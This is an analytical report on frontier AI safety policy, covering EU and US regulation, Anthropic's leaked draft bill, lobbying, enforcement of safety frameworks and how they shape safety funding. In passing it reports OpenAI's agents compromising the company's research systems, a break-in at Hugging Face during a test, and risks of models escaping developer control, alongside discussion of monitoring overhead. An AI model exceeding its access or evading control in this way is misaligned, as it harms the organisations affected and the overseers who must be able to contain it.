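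But the code goes further than most of the frameworks. It calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with fewer complaints.

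The European case suggests that voluntary practice is more useful to legislators once they have decided to regulate. They could borrow the companies' work and add to it, because a company that rejected the code would still have to obey the law.

### Who should regulate, Washington or the states

In the United States, companies increasingly argued about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that the federal government exempt AI companies from state rules if they entered a voluntary partnership with it. Google also asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. That spring, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

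Amodei had opposed it in a newspaper article, summarized in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies although no federal law required them to. Trade groups had cited the same fact to argue that California did not need SB 1047, but Amodei concluded that voluntary disclosure should be backed by a national transparency standard.

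By June 2026 the main proposals in Washington combined preemption with duties for developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

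OpenAI had published its own proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the proposal, found that OpenAI had specified the preemption of state law far more fully than the tests, thresholds or assessing institutions. If Congress also settled preemption first, state rules could disappear well before the federal ones worked.

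Eight days later Anthropic answered with a framework that included government-backed testing, modeled on aviation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* noted that California and New York already required published frameworks, and proposed adding regular risk reports and independent evaluation. It said preemption should be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate everything outside the specific safety functions that a federal law covered.

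### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. California's law uses the same figures to define the risks that a framework must cover, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could intervene.

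The word "imminent" could matter more than the figures. If a model had a one in twenty chance of helping someone kill thousands of people over the next three years, officials would have trouble showing that the danger was imminent, although few people would consider the risk acceptable.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published principles that differ from both.

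| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards or hold a license | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies, or organizations they license |
| Blocking a model | Easier than under Anthropic's draft | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Government decides, through a defined administrative process |
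| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Federal law mainly a minimum; states can go further in most areas |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry" about the draft's rules for blocking a model. A court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin thought this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

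Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He worried that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later. He also praised the draft's provisions on company security and said it dealt with escaped models and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

Anthropic first said that the text contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it.

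Amodei said more about the text in December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that he had not read it. In the translation by 凤凰网科技, he takes responsibility for two mistakes: packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and writing the preemption clause too broadly. He says he had meant it to cover one part of a larger law.

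He also defended making the government go to court. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never have to develop a careful procedure and may approve things too easily, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge could be stricter in practice. That may be true of some agencies, and a company that had just fought the Pentagon had good reason to fear arbitrary decisions. But his argument is not a reason for evaluators to certify themselves, or for a court to hear about only one kind of harm.

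Amodei maintains that Anthropic has always lobbied for exactly what it says in public. His admission about preemption counts against that, because the June framework called for a "surgical" clause and the draft contained a broad one. The mismatch may well have been carelessness, as he says, but legislators received the broad version in private, and the company promised to correct it only after a newspaper published it.

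### The five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed that any federal law on frontier AI should contain at least five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. A developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and also internal training or use.
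3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One possible form is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Anthropic was already trying out several of these, including embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait. The principles are the best example so far of a company testing a restraint on itself and then asking for a law imposing it on its rivals. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company could endanger the public. That statement would make it harder for a lobbyist to cite Anthropic's voluntary measures as an argument against a bill.

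The fifth principle is the least developed. A legislator would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate, an allowed rate of increase, and a rule for a developer that exceeded it by accident. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speedup varied so much with the method that a limit based on them would be very hard to enforce.

Amodei also opposed letting companies use compliance with the new law as a defense in lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on this and on letting states go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, likewise argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that complying with federal law should not give companies immunity.

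Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed. A company that expects a veto risks little by supporting a strong bill. If a bill has the votes to become law, the amendments Anthropic proposes will better show how much of the five principles it wants to keep. In 2024, its amendments to SB 1047 weakened enforcement, though Amodei would say that they gave the bill its only chance.

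### Money and access

Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. Most of Meta's total probably had little to do with frontier safety, because the company also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's use of social media.

Campaign money is easier to connect to AI laws. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later signed the White House accord for his company. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. By February 2026, Meta had put about $65 million into its own political funds for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates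 who favor AI safeguards.

These sums are better evidence of what the donors wanted than of what they got. Brockman's donations were personal, so they don't show what OpenAI's policy was. But one of its leaders endorsed voluntary controls while paying for a campaign against politicians who wrote mandatory ones, as critics of the commitments would predict. Anthropic's donation fits the view of the commitments' supporters about as well. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it already followed most of the practices that the laws would impose on competitors.

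Money is only one way companies influence policy. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials consider and which solutions seem reasonable. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that favored some goals over others.

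Safety frameworks could help companies exert influence through at least two of these channels. They define the problem as testing for particular dangerous abilities, and the companies hold most of the test results. But the interviews recorded experts' beliefs and did not measure whether industry had changed any particular law. An official might also adopt a company's proposal because it was the best one available. Amodei says that he read economic theories of regulatory capture while working on SB 1047 and concluded that critics mostly misapply the idea to AI. His judgment on this is less persuasive because he runs one of the companies in question.

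### When a published promise becomes enforceable

A law can make a company's voluntary framework binding even though legislators chose none of its rules. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false statements about whether it does. If the company skips a pre-release test it committed to in its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The company can change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

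The first public allegation came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect, when Fortune reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring protection against a misaligned model at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, but admitted the wording was ambiguous.

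Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so the Midas Project could do no more than publicize its complaint. But because the law refers to the company's framework, an unclear sentence in that framework became a question on which a state official could act. Much therefore depends on how the framework is drafted, and in this case the company that might have broken the rule had written it.

Consumer protection law is another way to enforce voluntary commitments, even where no AI law exists. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers. In general, it has to show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and that it mattered to the customer's decision. A false claim that a chatbot does not store conversations would be a fairly simple case. A broken promise about biological weapons would be harder, because someone who pays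 for help with email may never have considered the promise. Hospitals and banks that ask about safety before signing a contract could provide stronger evidence that it mattered.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic had warned the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking a particular promise.

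### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

Like compliance reviews, legal enforcement gives companies a reason to soften their wording. A developer that could be sued for breaking a promise to pause may instead promise only to "consider" pausing, which is almost impossible to breach.

The timing of Anthropic's largest retreat fits this concern. The company removed its promise to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. However, it gave other reasons, and Karnofsky had been pressing for a revision from inside. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties, so it could have left the promise in its voluntary policy at less legal risk. The law may have contributed to the change, but there is no good evidence that it was the main reason.

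The fines are too small to explain much. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Lawsuits bring other burdens, such as having to hand over internal documents, and an unfriendly administration could use an inquiry to punish a company for its politics. Amodei believes that parts of the government have been hostile to Anthropic partly because it campaigned for regulation. If companies conclude that detailed promises give hostile officials more to use against them, they will have reason to make fewer, even if the fines are small.

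Legislators could reduce this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain. SB 53 requires a developer to explain its thresholds and safeguards but lets it choose how strict they are, so it can lower its legal risk by choosing loose ones. Mandatory tests by licensed evaluators, as in Amodei's second principle, would apply regardless of what the company had promised. A legislature could also require a notice period, perhaps 90 days, before any loosening of a framework takes effect. Anthropic changed its insider security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under such a rule, the change would not have taken effect until after the release.

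## Which safety work gets funded

A safety framework affects how a company spends money as well as what it may release. Critics suspect that frameworks lead companies to fund the safety work they need to release their next model, and to leave other safety problems to people who have to raise money elsewhere. If they are right, a commitment could restrain a company and still leave important dangers almost unstudied.

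### How a release date attracts money

When a framework requires safeguards, they gain commercial value because the company can't sell the model until they work. Suppose a model will earn $20 million a week, and an extra $10 million would let the team building its weapons filters finish two weeks sooner. The company would gain $40 million in sales, so the request is easy to approve. A second team wants $10 million to study how a much more capable model might hide its aims. The company can launch its model without this research, so the request has to compete with every other long-term project, including ideas for making models better. Even a manager who cared equally about both dangers would find it easier to fund the filters.

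The company might take the $10 million from its long-term safety research, or it might find new money, which would reduce the share going to long-term research but not the amount. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's weapons filters fits the second possibility better, since people outside the safety teams did much of the work.

The effect also depends on what the framework requires before a release. Hubinger's 2023 plan would eventually have made scaling conditional on interpretability research, which would then have been as urgent as filters are now. Anthropic's old policy included a milder requirement, an "affirmative case" about misaligned models. When the company dropped that requirement in February 2026, alignment researchers could no longer cite it as a deadline.

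If frameworks drive spending in this way, we would expect companies to neglect safety work that isn't required for a release, and to neglect it more than universities do, since universities have no frameworks. We would also expect this gap to have grown after 2023.

### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the best available count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

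By this count, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' most influential safety papers were about alignment and testing, while research on bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to what happens once people use a model, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers matched.

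| Subject | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Academic, per 1,000 | Corporate, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Effects on behavior, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
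| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies published proportionally much less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, and twice as much on accuracy, which customers will pay for. The two groups differed little on the other subjects. If companies had matched the universities' overall rate, they would have published about 26 more of these papers in five years. That gap is real but small compared with the neglect both groups share. Frameworks can't explain why universities wrote so little about addictive chatbots.

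Strauss and colleagues blame companies' choice of safety research on commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harm. They think this philosophy also shaped the companies' risk frameworks, which would make the frameworks a result of these priorities rather than their cause. They add a legal motive, because a company that studies its users' conversations may find evidence that could be used to sue it. Outsiders can't easily do this research because the companies hold the data.

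Papers are also a poor measure of spending. The researchers found only four on moderation and filtering, yet Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into filters. A company may have good reasons not to publish how its filters work. And "alignment" in this study covers everything from making a chatbot follow instructions to controlling a superhuman system, so we can't tell from the count whether pre-release work displaced long-term alignment research. Nobody appears to have repeated the count for the period since March 2025, when most of the frameworks' thresholds began to matter.

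### Safety scores that rise with ability

Some work that a company or a donor funds as safety may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated this by comparing safety tests with tests of general ability. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one ability score per model, choosing the weights that made the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety test, and measured how well the rankings agreed.

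Suppose five models are ranked 1 to 5 by ability. If one safety test ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, only two have swapped places, and the rank correlation between ability and safety is 0.9. If another test ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.3. A developer could improve its score on the first test just by building a bigger model.

A test of calibration shows how this can happen. When a well-calibrated model's stated confidence is 60%, it is right 60% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 80% as its confidence scores 0.10. A weaker model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% scores 0.24, although its calibration is perfect. In the study, the Brier score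 had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | -0.31 |
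| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | -0.67 |
| Weapons knowledge, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | -0.88 |

A negative figure means that more capable models did worse on safety. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety tests they examined were closely tied to general ability. They say companies under public pressure still have an incentive to use such tests because they want to look responsible, as do researchers applying for grants, who want their work to sound like safety. They also suspect that people accept some research as safety work because a well-known safety team produced it.

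This is mostly good news for frameworks. Release decisions depend on dangers such as weapons knowledge and jailbreaks, which scaling made worse or failed to fix, so money spent on reducing them is unlikely to fund capability work labelled as safety. The tests on which scores rose with ability came largely from research on alignment and on supervising superhuman systems, which critics say the frameworks leave underfunded. A donor who wants to support that research needs to check carefully what a project would measure.

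The research still has value. Someone studying how a person could supervise a smarter machine needs difficult questions, and more capable models will always do better on those. The researchers also studied open models from 2024 and earlier, which are far less capable than today's, so some of the correlations have probably changed.

### Who pays for what

No frontier developer appears to publish a safety budget, let alone one broken down by purpose. Outside grants are easier to find. The table lists the largest or clearest sums, sorted by main use, although some are yearly budgets and others are one-off gifts or pledges.

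| Main use | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release safety work | AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | More than $10 million at its launch in 2023 |
| Pre-release tests by government | AISI's own budget | About £66 million a year in 2025 |
| Long-term alignment | Grants from OpenAI and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt | $10 million, 2023 |
| Long-term alignment, with some testing | Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | $40 million call for proposals, 2025 |
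| Long-term alignment | AISI's Alignment Project | £15 million in July 2025, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Harms after release | AISI's grants on AI's effects on society | £8.5 million, announced in 2024 |
| Harms after release | OpenAI's grants on AI and mental health | Up to $2 million, 2025 |
| Effects on society generally | Humanity AI, a group of American foundations | $500 million over five years, pledged in 2025 |
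| Independent oversight | The Audacious Project's support for METR | $17 million, 2024 |
| Slowing down, among other causes | Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, 2021 |

The industry's own fund fits the suspicion about frameworks. Its founders said it would mainly support new ways to test models for dangerous abilities, which they need when deciding whether to release a model. But companies also pay for some long-term research. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, and Anthropic also backs it.

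Philanthropists and governments have put more money into long-term alignment than the industry fund has put into testing. Some donors deliberately look for work that companies won't pay for, so they may have funded alignment because companies neglected it. But donors may also have funded it because they thought it was the most important problem, and the total doesn't show which explanation is right.

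Outside funding is small. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in as much as the AI Safety Fund's original $10 million about every 78 minutes. The cost of computing is an even bigger obstacle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the tenth of its research staff who used AI agents most were each using more than $7,000 of their output a day at list prices. An Alignment Project grant of £1 million, the usual maximum, would pay for one such researcher's agents for about 190 days, with nothing left for a salary. The companies' own decisions therefore mostly determine which problems get serious attention.

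Funding for slowing down AI development is the most lopsided. Buterin's gift is larger than everything else in the table except perhaps the foundations' pledge, but it was a single donation to one organization that also does other things. Companies have an obvious reason not to fund campaigns against their own products. In a small exception, the newsletter MTS found that an OpenAI job posting for safety researchers listed ways to verify a slowdown agreement among the possible research subjects, though no release depends on that work.

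### The promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had obtained by that date, to be used over four years.

The team never received more than an ordinary quarterly allocation, far below the promised 20%, according to the half-dozen sources interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it, reassigning the remaining 25 or so people. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what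 OpenAI actually spent*.

The promise was loosely worded. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second schedule, providing 1–2% in the first year would not have broken the promise. Because the 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, the promised amount became a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If OpenAI had started with 100 units and doubled its supply every year, an even split would have given the team 5 of 800 units in the final year, or 0.6%.

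OpenAI could still keep the promise literally, since the four years don't end until July 2027 and its computing power has grown enormously. But the public had heard that a fifth of the company's computers would go to a particular problem. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on that problem, said it had been "sailing against the wind".

The team's shortage of chips began before OpenAI's Preparedness Framework existed, according to Kahn's sources, although the sequence of events looks like strong support for the idea that frameworks displace long-term work. OpenAI published the framework in trial form in December 2023, while the team was struggling. After Leike left, Altman and Brockman described an approach to safety that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Kahn offers a different explanation for the shortage. Five sources said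 it worsened after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to fire Altman and lost his influence. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

### OpenAI's shift in August

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the company as having moved resources toward safety that August. Part of this is well documented. In the two and a half weeks after OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research systems in July, it used most of its computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models to test new safety and security measures. OpenAI could not resume normal training without those measures, so it prioritized them, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

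Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for its new monitoring. The overhead is 20% of the compute used by the monitored activity, so it is a smaller share of the company's computers than the 20% pledged in 2023. If the monitored activity used 30% of the computers, monitoring it would take another 6%.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra further, and the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. But the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the chips in this kind of training, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI says researchers redirected computing power they could no longer use for Astra to other work.

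So restricting a dangerous model did not by itself move resources to safety. OpenAI doesn't divide the figures by purpose, so some of the redirected training may have been safety research. But a commitment meant to change how a company uses its computers probably has to specify what to use them for instead.

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, told MTS that his job and many others at the company were shifting toward alignment. But OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its AI safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a safety nonprofit, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. The need to keep researchers gives a company a reason to fund safety work even if it has no safety framework.

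The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The team assessed catastrophic risks from models, so releases depended directly on its work. If the report is right, even a direct role in releases did not fully protect the team. Alternatively, OpenAI may have kept the work and moved the people who did it, which an outsider could easily mistake for a closure.

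### Anthropic's transfer in November

When Anthropic postponed its next training run, it also said it was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. It had already moved dozens from its core capability teams in the months before. Constantin notes that the new group included several of its most senior capability leaders. Reassigning senior leaders is a better sign of commitment than hiring 100 juniors, because the leaders are hard to replace and rivals would gladly hire them.

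Anthropic is moving people to security, safeguards and alignment. The first two are standard pre-release work. Alignment could mean a long-term research program or fixing faults in the next model, and Anthropic tied the effort to the model it plans to start training in January. The company has not said how many people are going to each area.

Anthropic moved more people into alignment nine months after it removed its requirement to make an affirmative case about misalignment. The policy was by then putting less pressure on it to fund alignment, so the transfer counts against a strict version of the mechanism. Its managers may have been alarmed by what they saw in their models, regardless of what the policy required.

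Headcount may also be a weaker measure than it used to be. If AI agents do a growing share of the research, the remaining capability staff can direct more of them. Anthropic could also hire replacements. A useful follow-up, perhaps by an embedded evaluator, would compare the computing power each group used in October 2026 and the following April.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment for its work inside Anthropic, only free use of the company's models. In August, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to assess its models' behavior. In November, it presented assessors from four organizations. It is less clear who pays for these assessors.

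We have good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who pays an inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, a team of economists including Esther Duflo randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

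METR refuses fees, which removes the most direct version of this problem, but it still works by invitation. A company that disliked its conclusions could decline to invite it back. Its staff might also want to work for one of the companies someday. It is reassuring that METR has published some unwelcome findings, including its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, but a reader can't know what an evaluator with a guaranteed right to return would have written.

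Philanthropic funding also creates a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, another major funder of AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic, though Moskovitz has reportedly moved much of his stake into a nonprofit. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Their shares are now publicly traded, so much of the money for monitoring AI companies may soon come from Anthropic's success. An organization applying to these donors for its next grant might hesitate to argue that Anthropic should stop. Still, donors can hold shares and support honest criticism, and people who made money from AI are more likely than most to care about its dangers.

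A central fund like the one in Gujarat would deal with much of this. Companies could pay into it in proportion to their computing power, and a government body could assign the evaluators. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company will hire its own auditors.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Long-term projects unrelated to safety have also lost resources at OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), citing 10 current and former employees, reported that the company had moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's vice-president of research left over the change. If long-term work on making models more capable is losing resources just as long-term safety work is, competition from Google and Anthropic is probably a bigger cause than any safety framework.

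Some problems are also much easier to spend money on. A team can test a jailbreak filter in a week and see whether it improved. By contrast, Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A manager with another $10 million to spend could reasonably choose the filter, even without a safety framework or a launch date to meet.

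A shortage of people could produce the same result. Few researchers have experience with long-term alignment, and grants can't quickly create more. This explains slow spending by donors fairly well, but it doesn't explain Superalignment, where OpenAI had recruited the researchers and then refused them chips.

Frameworks seem most influential when a particular model needs a particular safeguard, as with Anthropic's filters or the July tests at OpenAI. Competition and managers' own beliefs seem to have more influence than frameworks on how companies divide their research budgets over several years.

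### Is pre-release work what the danger requires?

Supporters of the frameworks can accept that release dates influence which safety work gets funded and argue that they should. A model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous now, while the problem of controlling a superintelligence may look quite different by the time anyone has to solve it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and better monitoring might have stopped it. Ren and colleagues' results support this view, since models' weapons knowledge grew with their general ability and would not have gone away by itself.

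The argument depends a lot on how much time is left. Christiano expects fixes to today's training methods to help for the next few generations of models. He also thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year. If he is even roughly right, there is almost no difference left between current and long-term risks, and a company that funds only the safety work its next release requires could reach the hardest problem with very little research to draw on.

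The argument also doesn't justify neglecting harm to people who already use the models. Families have sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Yet Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers and found none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. To study these harms, researchers would need conversations that the companies hold. A framework that required evidence about such harm before a release would probably get the research done sooner than another grant program.
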